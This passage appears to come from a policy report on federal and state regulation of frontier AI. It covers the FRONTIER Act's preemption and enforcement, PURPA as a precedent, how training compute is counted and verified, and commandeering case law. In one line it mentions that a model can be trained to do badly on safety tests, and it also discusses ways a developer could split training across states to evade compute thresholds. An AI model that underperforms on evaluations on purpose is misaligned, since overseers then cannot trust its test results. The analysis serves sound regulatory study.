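Either the US attorney general or a state attorney general who had opted in could sue for the penalty. The state would normally have to send the federal government notice and a copy of the complaint before suing, and the US attorney general could then join the case. A state could not sue while a federal suit over the same violation was pending. If the state sued first and the federal government then filed its own suit, the state's case would pause.

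The federal government could therefore take over a case, but it could not block a state by doing nothing. Ohio's suit would resume if a court dismissed the federal suit without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might still end a stronger state case.

This enforcement power has some advantages over PURPA's. Unlike a small power producer, an attorney general has public lawyers and does not need to win a contract at the end. The bill does not limit a state attorney general to violations that harmed the state's own residents, so one state could in principle enforce a developer's reporting duties for the whole country, even if most others never opted in. But a whistleblower, a customer or a rival company could not sue to enforce the reporting rules, whereas a power producer could sue under PURPA.

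Only the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the states would have no part in those orders. Developers that disobey could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

### What the July bill would have done to state laws

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of state laws its preemption clause is aimed at. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The clause would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

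- disclosing how they manage and test for catastrophic risks
- having outsiders audit or verify that work
- reporting safety incidents to a government body

States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers.

The June draft had gone further and would have preempted any state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Roll Call (2026) reported that these laws included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it in that form. It recommended narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

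The sponsors spent seven weeks narrowing the clause, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. In the same release, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute, called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw some flaws. AB 2013 would probably have survived the July version, because it requires a general summary of training data, not a disclosure about catastrophic risk.

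But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit, after which the June draft's preemption would have expired unless Congress renewed it. The July version's preemption had no end date, so states would not have regained their powers automatically if the federal rules had turned out to be weak.

The July clause also covered more companies than the federal duties meant to replace state law. It applied to any business that trains or owns an AI model, but the bill's reporting duties began at 10^26 operations. A company that trains a biology model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the bill, yet a state apparently couldn't require it to report safety incidents. A court might read the clause more narrowly, since its headings refer to "frontier AI". According to the sponsors' summary, the clause matches the functions that the federal law takes over. It does cover the same subjects,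 but it applies to companies that have no duties under the federal law.

The phrase "new substantive obligations" could also have caused disputes. California might have argued that SB 53's obligations were not new because companies had been following them since January, though the sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading. The disputes over PURPA's legally enforceable obligations suggest that this kind of ambiguity is worth resolving before a law passes.

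### From preemption to a federal floor

Trahan's November revisions would replace the preemption clause with a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed but not weaken. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors chose the same approach. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Republican, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

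By early December the SAFE AI Act had become a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that neither of these bills nor the revised FRONTIER Act would preempt stronger state laws. They called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the federal government power to block dangerous models.

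Preemption may well return in the Senate. In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not published a text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. In March, the White House had recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

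The case for preemption is strongest for paperwork. If fifty states each required a different form for the same incident, developers would have less time to deal with the incident itself, and the public would gain little. Obernolte has argued that developers need clear national rules. The case is weaker for duties that the federal law lacks. If Congress passed a law without audits, preempting Illinois's audit requirement would remove a check without replacing it. A federal minimum that states could exceed would preserve the audit but leave some of the duplicate paperwork, unless states agreed to accept the federal form.

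Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that it judges at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that follows the designated rule then satisfies the state requirement.

### The White House accord

The federal government has also obtained voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

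If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors about a year before Illinois starts to require audits. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so an auditor hired in December may have to begin by deciding what to check. The accord is voluntary, so it can't preempt state law, and breaking a commitment carries no statutory fine. It gives states no role, but a state could still turn the same commitments into legal duties.

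### How close the proposals come to PURPA

None of these federal proposals divides the work like section 210 of PURPA, which required every state commission to carry out federal rules. The FRONTIER Act would leave both the rules and the reports to the Commerce Department. A state's only role in the federal scheme would be to receive copies of the reports and to sue, and both would be optional. If a state did neither, developers there would have the same duties, and the US attorney general could still enforce them.

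The Great American AI Act draft differs from PURPA just as much, for the same reasons. The SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would give states more freedom to write additional laws of their own, but would not have them carry out the federal one. MONITOR differs from PURPA even more, because a single federal regulator would approve each model. Blackburn's chatbot rules would share enforcement with the states but leave rule-writing to the Federal Trade Commission. No proposal resembles Title I either, since none would have states hold hearings on a federal standard.

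PURPA offers one precedent for a federal floor. FERC originally held that states could set higher prices than the federal rule required, but it abandoned that view in 1995. If Congress wants to let states require more than a federal AI reporting rule does, saying so in the statute would be safer than leaving the question to an agency.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would have had the role closest to a state commission's. They would judge whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like avoided cost, this judgment depends on estimates of things that have not happened. Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence, and each developer would choose which verifier to hire.

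Similar developers could therefore get different answers under one federal law, even with no state involved. A developer might also look for the least demanding verifier. An electricity producer could not easily do the same with state commissions, because moving a wind farm to another state is harder than hiring a different verifier. The bill offers some protection by requiring the under secretary to approve a verifier's methods and to revoke its licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately controlled. The under secretary could also order a fresh assessment at any time. How uniform the assessments were would depend largely on how strictly the under secretary used these powers.

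## How is training compute counted and checked, and where could states differ?

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the chips that trained it. The two estimates usually agree within a factor of two, which is close enough to rank models by training compute but too imprecise to show whether a model near a legal threshold has crossed it. The total also depends on which activities a regulator counts.

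### Two ways to estimate the same number

The first method starts from the model. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and engineers often call its weights parameters. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

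The formula uses active parameters because some models use only part of their network for each token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than a more detailed calculation.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

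Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^25 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second at 40% utilisation. On that cluster, the run takes 2.25 million seconds, or about 26 days.

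An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates would still have to guess the utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put between 20% and 60% for most language models. At 30%, the same 26 days would give about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% about 1.1 × 10^26. Both guesses are reasonable, but only the second puts the model above a threshold of 10^26.

The two methods give closer estimates when more is known about the training run, but the estimates still differed by a factor of 1.4 on average for 23 models with enough published information to use both. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and apply the threshold to the geometric mean of the two.

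The European Commission (2025) asks for less in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer may use either method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, if a developer estimated 9 × 10^25, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^26. One American state might apply its threshold to the developer's best estimate, while another might apply it to the top of the margin of error.

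### What goes into the total

After the 26-day run, the developer in the example uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that score well. This takes another 2 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. If State A counts only the original run and State B also counts reinforcement learning, the developer is a frontier developer only in State B.

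The U.S. House text of the July FRONTIER Act would settle this disagreement by counting both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

The last phrase in that list is harder to apply because some substantial modifications need almost no compute. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. The under secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for these modifications. The counting rule doesn't mention several other activities that can use a lot of compute.

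| Activity | EU guidelines | July FRONTIER Act | What a state might still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, but training a separate model to score the attempts does not | Counts | Whether the attempts count, or only the changes to the weights |
| Generated training data | Counts unless the data is public | No specific rule | Whether to count it at all |
| Distillation | Training the larger "teacher" model does not count | No specific rule | Whether to add the teacher's compute |
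| Abandoned runs | Failed experiments do not count | No specific rule | How to treat a run that restarts from a midpoint |
| Models built on earlier ones | The compute behind inherited weights counts | The original run and later changes count | Whether another company's original run counts |

The first row can matter a lot, because generating attempts may take far more computation than learning from them. In AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, choosing a move took about 540 times as many operations as training on it. Erben and colleagues would count both. The ratio for a language model may be very different, but suppose generating attempts took three quarters of the 2 × 10^25 operations in the example. A state that counted only the operations used to change the weights would get a total of 9.5 × 10^25, which would put the model back under the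 threshold.

Specialists disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate training data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would generally leave this compute out, because a developer can reuse the data for other models and an auditor may be unable to tell which model produced it.

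*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and staff at Google DeepMind, estimates that generating data for the model phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, the long first run on a large body of text. Phi-4 is an extreme case, but the same share in the worked example would add 2.25 × 10^25 operations and take that model past 10^26 before any reinforcement learning.

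In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance while using 3% as much compute. A developer whose teacher model passed 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer no matter how a state counted the student's compute. But if the state left the teacher's compute out of the student's total, the student might not count as a frontier model, and the developer might not have to publish a report when releasing it.

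Rules for combined models can change the total tenfold. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one larger model, the total under the Commission's guidelines is the sum, 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25.

States could also differ on who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company making the changes takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such cut-off, and it doesn't specify whether the original training run counts if a different company carried it out. A state that read the definition broadly could treat a small firm as a frontier developer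 for lightly adjusting someone else's model.

Some counting choices are already fairly settled. The Commission and the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agree that every operation should count equally, whatever its numerical precision. Both also exclude discarded experiments and calculations repeated only to save memory. The Commission's counting rules fit in a short annex, so a US agency could probably prevent most disagreements over counting without writing a long regulation.

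The remaining disagreements would affect few models, mostly those within a factor of about two of the threshold. If a developer used 5 × 10^26 operations for its original run, none of the choices in the table would bring the count below 10^26.

### What an outsider can check

Existing compute rules depend on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify these figures. He rated 20 possible mechanisms by how close they were to practical use.

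The most direct evidence is the developer's own records, including the number of chips, the hours they ran, their utilisation and the number of training tokens. An auditor with legal access can examine these today. Comparing the two estimates helps catch large errors, and Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a violation. The comparison would not catch the developer in the earlier example who reported 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^26, because that understatement, a factor of 1.3, is smaller than the average gap between the two estimates.

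The auditor would therefore have to read the underlying logs, which can be very large. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. This would make the work manageable, but the auditor would have to rely on the developer's summary.

Cloud companies can provide a separate check because they already record, for billing, which chips a customer rents, for how long and with what network connections. Ansari rated these records usable now. They give an upper limit on training compute, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work.

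Software can also help identify training from the way a cluster uses power, memory and its network. It did so with 95% accuracy in work that Ansari reviewed, but nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguised their activity. Cloud records are less useful if the developer owns the data centre or belongs to the same company as the cloud provider.

Regulators could find unreported training runs by asking chip makers about large sales and keeping a map of big clusters. The cluster in the worked example has a combined peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, about the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required owners to report. The map would show which owners had enough computing power to train a frontier model, but officials would still have to find out which of them had trained one.

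Power use is harder to interpret. Data centres already meter their electricity, and the readings are enough to show that a large site is busy. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as training.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) describes a way to detect training from a site's power use. Chips that train a large model together alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls at the same pace. In simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It still needs to be tested at a real data centre.

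*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) describes a check much closer to the chip. The method records the current a chip draws during permitted work, then looks for departures from that pattern. It flagged nearly all the prohibited training the researchers tried, but it depends on an honest recording of the permitted work.

Both methods detect training without measuring how much compute it used. A small experiment, *FLOP Around and Find Out*, estimated the number of operations, mainly from power use. On two older Nvidia chips, the typical error was about 10% when nobody tried to mislead the estimator. If the same accuracy held for a frontier cluster, a state with an estimate of 9.5 × 10^25 operations still couldn't be sure whether its law applied. A regulator also can't determine from a power reading whether the compute used to generate a batch of data belongs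 in the total.

Site inspections are possible now if the law gives inspectors a right of entry. Inspectors could count the chips and identify their type, which would give the first two terms of the hardware formula. They would still need records for utilisation and running time, unless the chips had counters that their owner could not alter. Nvidia's H100 chips already have performance counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak evidence if the operator is dishonest. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

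For the next few years, a state would mostly have to rely on company and cloud records, and on employees willing to speak up when a reported figure is false. Erben and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels for such employees, which a state could set up without new technology.

### Where the training happens

Much of the physical evidence may be in a state with no frontier AI law. In July 2024 xAI's cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, became the first to reach 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Erben and colleagues. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is also in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Inspectors from California, New York or Illinois have no general right to enter a building there.

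A developer can also divide the work between states. Suppose the company in the worked example performs 6 × 10^25 operations of its original run in State A and 3 × 10^25 in State B, then does the reinforcement learning in State C. The total is still 1.1 × 10^26, but the chip and power records in each state show a run well below 10^26. Only the developer is sure to have all the records, although a cloud company that served all three sites might have most of them.

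Reinforcement learning may be especially easy to move. It involves running the model many times to generate attempts, and Erben and colleagues note that developers can spread this kind of work over smaller sites more efficiently than they can pre-training.

Each state could require the developer to report its national total, but the state would need help from other states to check that total against meters or chips outside its borders. The EU has a similar problem, since about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues conclude that the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or work with other governments. Congress could give a federal agency access to sites in all fifty states, but the agency would have the same problem as the EU if part of a training run took place in another country.

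### Does compute still indicate risk?

Checking training compute is useful only if the figure helps regulators find dangerous models. Epoch AI argues that it is becoming less reliable for this purpose. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training used 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more pre-training compute consistently produced a more capable model. Developers now get large improvements from methods other than pre-training.

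Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. On a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77% compared with GPT-4o's 48%, but it also took longer to produce each answer. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Tools such as web search and coding software can improve a model's performance further without more training.

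Defenders of thresholds reply that compute only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to trigger notification and further testing, whose results can guide any safety measures. Regulators can also know the figure early, because a developer plans its compute before training begins, whereas test scores exist only afterwards. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a test. Epoch AI accepts much of this and expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing first in models that use the most compute.

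The case for compute as a first filter is stronger for false alarms than for missed models. A developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold does some unnecessary paperwork, but regulators may never examine a dangerous model that falls below it. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could only raise the threshold, so the case is weaker there.

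Regulators also have reasons to move a threshold in either direction. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. An office with few staff might raise its threshold to keep the number manageable, but more efficient training methods are a reason to lower it. If states could set their own thresholds, one might defensibly raise its threshold while another lowered it.

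## In what forms can Congress hand a reporting rule to the states, and how has each worked?

Congress can order an AI developer to send its reports to a state office, but it cannot order the office to check them. The Constitution forbids the federal government from ordering a state to legislate or to administer a federal programme, which is called commandeering. The Supreme Court first struck down a law on this ground in 1992, ten years after it upheld PURPA, so Congress may no longer be able to use parts of PURPA's design.

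### Why PURPA survived in 1982

Mississippi and its utility commission argued that PURPA invaded powers the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states. A federal trial judge agreed, writing that the state was not "a robot, or lackey" of the federal government. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). Five justices upheld all the provisions Mississippi challenged, and the other four would have struck down at least part of the duty to consider.

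The majority found section 210 the easiest part of the Act to uphold, though they thought it looked the most intrusive. FERC's regulations let a commission comply by settling disputes between utilities and small producers, and Mississippi's commission already settled similar disputes. The majority relied on *Testa v. Katt*, a 1947 case which held that Rhode Island courts could not refuse to hear claims under a federal price-control law when they heard similar claims under state law. They applied the same principle to a commission acting like a court, which could satisfy section 210 "simply by opening its doors to claimants".

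FERC's decision to give the states so much latitude therefore helped save the statute. If FERC had ordered every commission to write detailed regulations, the justices would have found it harder to describe the states' duty as settling disputes. The same latitude later allowed the states to offer very unequal contracts.

The Court upheld Title I for a different reason. Congress could have taken over the regulation of private utilities completely, so it could also let the states continue on the condition that they consider federal standards. A state that stopped regulating utilities would not have to consider them. The Court acknowledged that states were unlikely to stop and that the choice was difficult, especially since Congress had not provided a federal regulator to take their place, but it did not think this made Title I unconstitutional.

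PURPA also made state commissions report to the Secretary of Energy every year for about ten years on how they had considered the standards. The Court upheld that duty too, because it applied only to states that chose to keep regulating. Congress had authorised up to $40 million for each of 1979 and 1980 to help cover their costs under the Act.

In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), O'Connor, joined by two other justices, objected that Titles I and III conscripted state commissions into "the national bureaucratic army". Ten years later, she wrote the decision that turned her general concern into a rule.

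### What the Court has ruled out since

That decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. United States* (1992), concerned low-level radioactive waste. From 1979 only three sites, in Nevada, Washington and South Carolina, accepted such waste from the whole country. Congress adopted a plan based largely on a proposal from the National Governors' Association and used three incentives to make each state provide for its own waste:

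- States that met a series of deadlines received a share of the surcharges that the three sites collected.
- States that missed them could face higher charges and then lose access to the sites.
- A state that still had no solution by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste if its producer asked, and pay for damage caused by any delay.

The Court upheld the first two incentives and struck down the third, which made states choose between regulating as Congress directed and taking the waste. Congress had no power to impose either option.

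In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule from legislatures to individual officials. The Brady Act of 1993, a gun-control law, required local police chiefs and sheriffs to make a reasonable effort to check handgun buyers within five business days, until a national computer system was ready. Two sheriffs, from Montana and Arizona, sued. The federal government argued that the work was limited and temporary and involved no policymaking.

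The Court rejected each of these points, five to four. It reasoned that deciding how much effort is "reasonable" is itself a policy choice, and that an order that left no discretion would intrude on a state's independence at least as much. It refused to weigh the burden on the sheriffs against the benefits of the checks.

Justice Stevens, in dissent, noted that the checks had stopped about 6,600 sales a month to potentially dangerous buyers between 1994 and 1996. He also asked what would happen if an emergency required a national response before federal staff were available. His question matters for AI because a new federal office might need years to hire enough engineers. Under the majority's rule, Congress would have to ask for the states' help in the meantime.

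*Printz* also read *FERC v. Mississippi* narrowly. The majority said the 1982 decision had approved only conditions on states that chose to regulate, and a duty on state agencies to apply federal law when they acted as judges. The majority had "no doubt" that the case would have come out differently if it had involved the commission's work other than deciding cases. Under this reading, Congress can still make a commission hear a small producer's claim, but it probably could not make an unwilling commission design a standard contract or audit a utility's forecasts, except as part of deciding a case.

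In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that prohibited states from authorising sports betting. The law's defenders, including the federal government, argued that it only prohibited states from acting and did not command them to act. The justices called that distinction "empty" because telling a legislature what it may not enact is also a direct order.

*Murphy* also limits preemption to federal laws that regulate private parties, either by restricting them or by giving them rights. The Court's example was a clause in the airline deregulation law that gave airlines a right to set fares without state interference, even though Congress worded it as an instruction to the states. A clause that freed AI developers from state reporting duties would probably meet this test, but an order that only told legislatures to stop passing AI laws, without affecting anyone's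 private rights, would not.

In *Murphy*, the Court left PURPA's duty to consider in place but called it a "modest requirement" and noted that it had approved the duty well before *New York* and *Printz*. Congress could try to copy that duty, but a more demanding version would carry a serious legal risk.

### Can Congress make states hand over information?

*Printz* left open whether Congress can require states only to provide information. The government had cited federal laws that did this, and the majority said they did not raise the "precise issue" before it, which was forced state participation in running a federal programme. In a separate opinion, Justice O'Connor gave the example of a law requiring state and local police to report missing children to the Justice Department.

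A state could also cite the opinion to refuse a demand for its own files. When the dissenters said that Congress could require private people to supply information about gun buyers, the majority replied that the sheriffs' information belonged to the state and that the sheriffs had access to it only as officials.

Lower courts have since disagreed about the related question of whether a federal immigration statute, section 1373, is constitutional. It stops states from forbidding their officials to share a person's immigration status with federal authorities, but doesn't require the officials to share it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *“Sanctuary” Jurisdictions* (2025), the federal appeals court for New York upheld the statute because it protected voluntary cooperation. In 2018 two trial courts held it unconstitutional because it took away local governments' control of their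 own officers. Appeals courts affirmed the results in those cases without deciding the constitutional question.

Recent rulings have tended to favour the states. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes an Illinois decision that relied on *Printz* and *Murphy* to protect a state's right to refuse to cooperate. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed a challenge to Colorado laws that limit the collection and disclosure of personal information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Sanctuary Laws Survive Trump Administration Challenge* (2026). The judge thought a federal victory would let Congress conscript the state's resources. The California Attorney General (2026) filed a brief making a similar argument in a dispute over New York's limits on sharing information.

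These cases are about personal records and immigration, so they do not settle how courts would treat AI reports. Congress could avoid most of the problem by requiring developers to send a copy of their reports to a federal agency, since that is an ordinary duty on a private company. It would need a state's cooperation only for information that only the state had, such as an inspector's notes or an incident report filed under California's own law.

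In *Printz*, the Court released sheriffs from having to accept the forms that gun dealers sent them, but it did not decide whether dealers still had to send them. An AI rule that named only state offices as recipients could likewise leave developers sending reports to offices that were free to ignore them.

### Which parts of PURPA Congress could copy

| Part of PURPA | Could Congress use it for AI reporting? |
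|---|---|
| Utilities must disclose cost data under federal rules | Yes, because the duty falls on private companies |
| State tribunals must hear claims under federal rules | Yes, if they already hear similar claims |
| States must consider a federal standard | Probably, but only in states that choose to regulate the same subject |
| States must report to a federal agency on their own work | Uncertain, and safer as a condition of funding or of continued regulation |
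| State agencies must write rules, or collect and check reports | No, unless the state agrees |

The form in the second row would be less useful for AI than it was for electricity. A wind farm and a utility can bring a contract dispute to a commission, which must decide it. A reporting rule normally involves only a developer and a government, so no second private party can bring a claim. Congress could create one, for example by letting a dismissed whistleblower sue in state court, but a court hearing that case is not inspecting anyone's compute records.

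The duty to consider would also reach fewer states. In 1978 most, if not all, states regulated electric utilities and could hardly stop, which gave Congress strong leverage over them. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, but a state without one could ignore a federal request to hold hearings. A rule like Title I would apply to the states that have already acted, and even they could escape it by repealing their laws.

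Congress can still ask states to do more than the Constitution lets it require. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein describes cooperative federalism as one way Congress could govern AI, with federal and state bodies working together within a national framework. He doubts the country is close to agreeing on what such a framework should achieve. Congress can choose from four forms used in older federal programmes.

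| Form | Example | If a state does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approved state programme | Workplace safety | A federal agency does the work |
| Company reports to state bodies | Chemical inventories | Companies still owe reports, but nobody may use them |
| Reporting as a condition of a grant | Deaths in custody | The state may lose some money |
| Enforcement by state attorneys general | Health privacy | A federal agency can still enforce the rule |

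### Approved state programmes: workplace safety

Congress can invite states to run a federal programme and have a federal agency run it in the states that decline. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for surface coal mining in 1981. It later explained in *Murphy* that a state that did not want to regulate mines could leave the entire burden to the federal government. PURPA did not provide for a federal agency to take over in states that declined.

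Workplace safety has worked in a similar way since the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. A state submits a plan to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which approves it if the state's standards and enforcement are at least as effective as OSHA's. OSHA pays up to half of the plan's running costs, reviews the state's performance and can withdraw its approval. Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico have plans that cover private employers, and OSHA inspects private workplaces everywhere else.

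The federal fallback gives employees some protection whatever their state decides, but it is slow to start once a state has taken over enforcement. Between January 2008 and June 2009, 25 workers died in Nevada, which runs its own programme. OSHA reviewed the state's investigations of those deaths and found serious weaknesses, including poorly trained inspectors. The review led OSHA to look more closely at the other state programmes, which it was already responsible for monitoring.

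*Workplace Safety and Health* (2013), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that states with their own plans had trouble filling inspectors' jobs because of low salaries, hiring freezes and a shortage of qualified candidates. Inspectors they trained often left for better-paid work in companies or the federal government. OSHA responded to struggling states with advice, extra monitoring and letters to governors, but set no firm deadlines for improvement. GAO also found that the law might not let OSHA quickly resume enforcement alongside a state, so poor performance could continue for years.

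Lack of money was therefore the main cause of the gaps, and weak federal checking let them last. OSHA's cost sharing can make a shortage worse because OSHA can pay no more than the state does. If each pays $5 million and the state cuts its share to $4 million, OSHA must cut its share too, and the programme loses $2 million. In 2012 Hawaii, short of staff and money, agreed to let OSHA take back part of the state's work.

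State reluctance caused fewer conflicts. In 2012 Arizona passed a law that let many home builders work without conventional fall protection at heights of up to 15 feet, while the federal limit was 6 feet. OSHA could see from the two heights that Arizona's rule was not "at least as effective" as the federal one, but it did not formally reject the rule until February 2015. The state then went back to the federal standard. The same test is much harder to apply to the quality of an inspection, which is where Nevada had failed.

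An AI programme of this kind would need a federal office that could take over a state's programme at short notice. If Congress expected most states to take part and gave the office only a small staff, its threat to withdraw a state's approval would not be very convincing.

### Reports sent to state bodies: hazardous chemicals

Congress has also required companies to report directly to state and local bodies. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Two years later Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created two reporting systems for American companies.

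Under section 312, a company that stores more than a set amount of a hazardous chemical must file an inventory every year with a state emergency commission, a local planning committee and the local fire department, but not with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under section 313, larger industrial users of listed toxic chemicals report to both the EPA and the state what they release into the air, water and land. The law requires the EPA to put these reports in a national database, the Toxics Release Inventory.

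Anyone can therefore use one federal source to compare a chemical company's reported releases in Texas and Ohio. But to find out how much of a chemical the company stores in each state, a researcher may have to ask two state offices, which may keep their records in different formats and release them on different terms.

The weakness of the first system became clear on 17 April 2013, when ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at a fertiliser company in West, Texas. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The company had told Texas that it stored up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, 1,350 times the 400 pounds that would normally require a report to the federal Department of Homeland Security. It had not reported to the department, which collects such reports to prevent theft by terrorists.

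After the explosion, GAO tried to count similar sites and concluded in *Chemical Safety* (2014) that nobody knew the national total. At least 1,300 facilities in 47 states had reported ammonium nitrate to Homeland Security, excluding sites below the reporting limits and those that had failed to report. State offices held other records but had no duty to share them with federal agencies. OSHA had safety rules for storing ammonium nitrate but did not require companies to report how much they had. It had last inspected the West plant in 1985.

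These gaps arose because Congress had split the reporting among agencies that used different thresholds, and no federal official was responsible for combining the results. State reluctance does not explain them, since Texas had received the inventory and federal law did not require it to pass the information on.

The Act's definitions added to the problem because they exempt fertiliser that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer, which left some farm suppliers reasonably unsure whether they had to report. Ammonium nitrate was missing from the list of extremely hazardous substances that trigger local emergency planning, so a company could correctly report a large stockpile without causing anyone to prepare for an explosion. Congress also gave the state commissions and local committees little funding for their new work.

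The Toxics Release Inventory would not have prevented the disaster. It records releases, not stockpiles, and many of its figures are companies' own estimates. It is better evidence that a federal copy in a common format makes national comparisons possible. But federal agencies also failed to share what they knew with one another, so a federal copy is useful only if the agency that holds it can recognise a danger and alert the agency that can act on it.

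The Act also has a constitutional weakness. It directs each governor to appoint a state emergency commission, or to act as the commission until they appoint one. Congress wrote this six years before *New York v. United States*. If Congress used the same wording for AI reports today, a state that challenged it would have a good chance in court.

### Reporting as a condition of grants: deaths in custody

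Congress can offer states money on the condition that they collect information, even when it might not be able to order them to collect it. The Congressional Research Service lists four limits on such conditions. Congress must state clearly what a state has to do and what happens if it does not. The condition must be related to the purpose of the money. The offer must not be so large that a state has no real choice, and the condition must not lead the state to violate the Constitution.

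The Death in Custody Reporting Act of 2013, which became law in December 2014, uses this method. States that receive a federal criminal-justice grant must report every three months on people who die during arrest, in jail or in prison. Each report must identify the person and the agency involved and briefly describe what happened. If a state does not comply, the Attorney General may reduce its grant by up to 10%.

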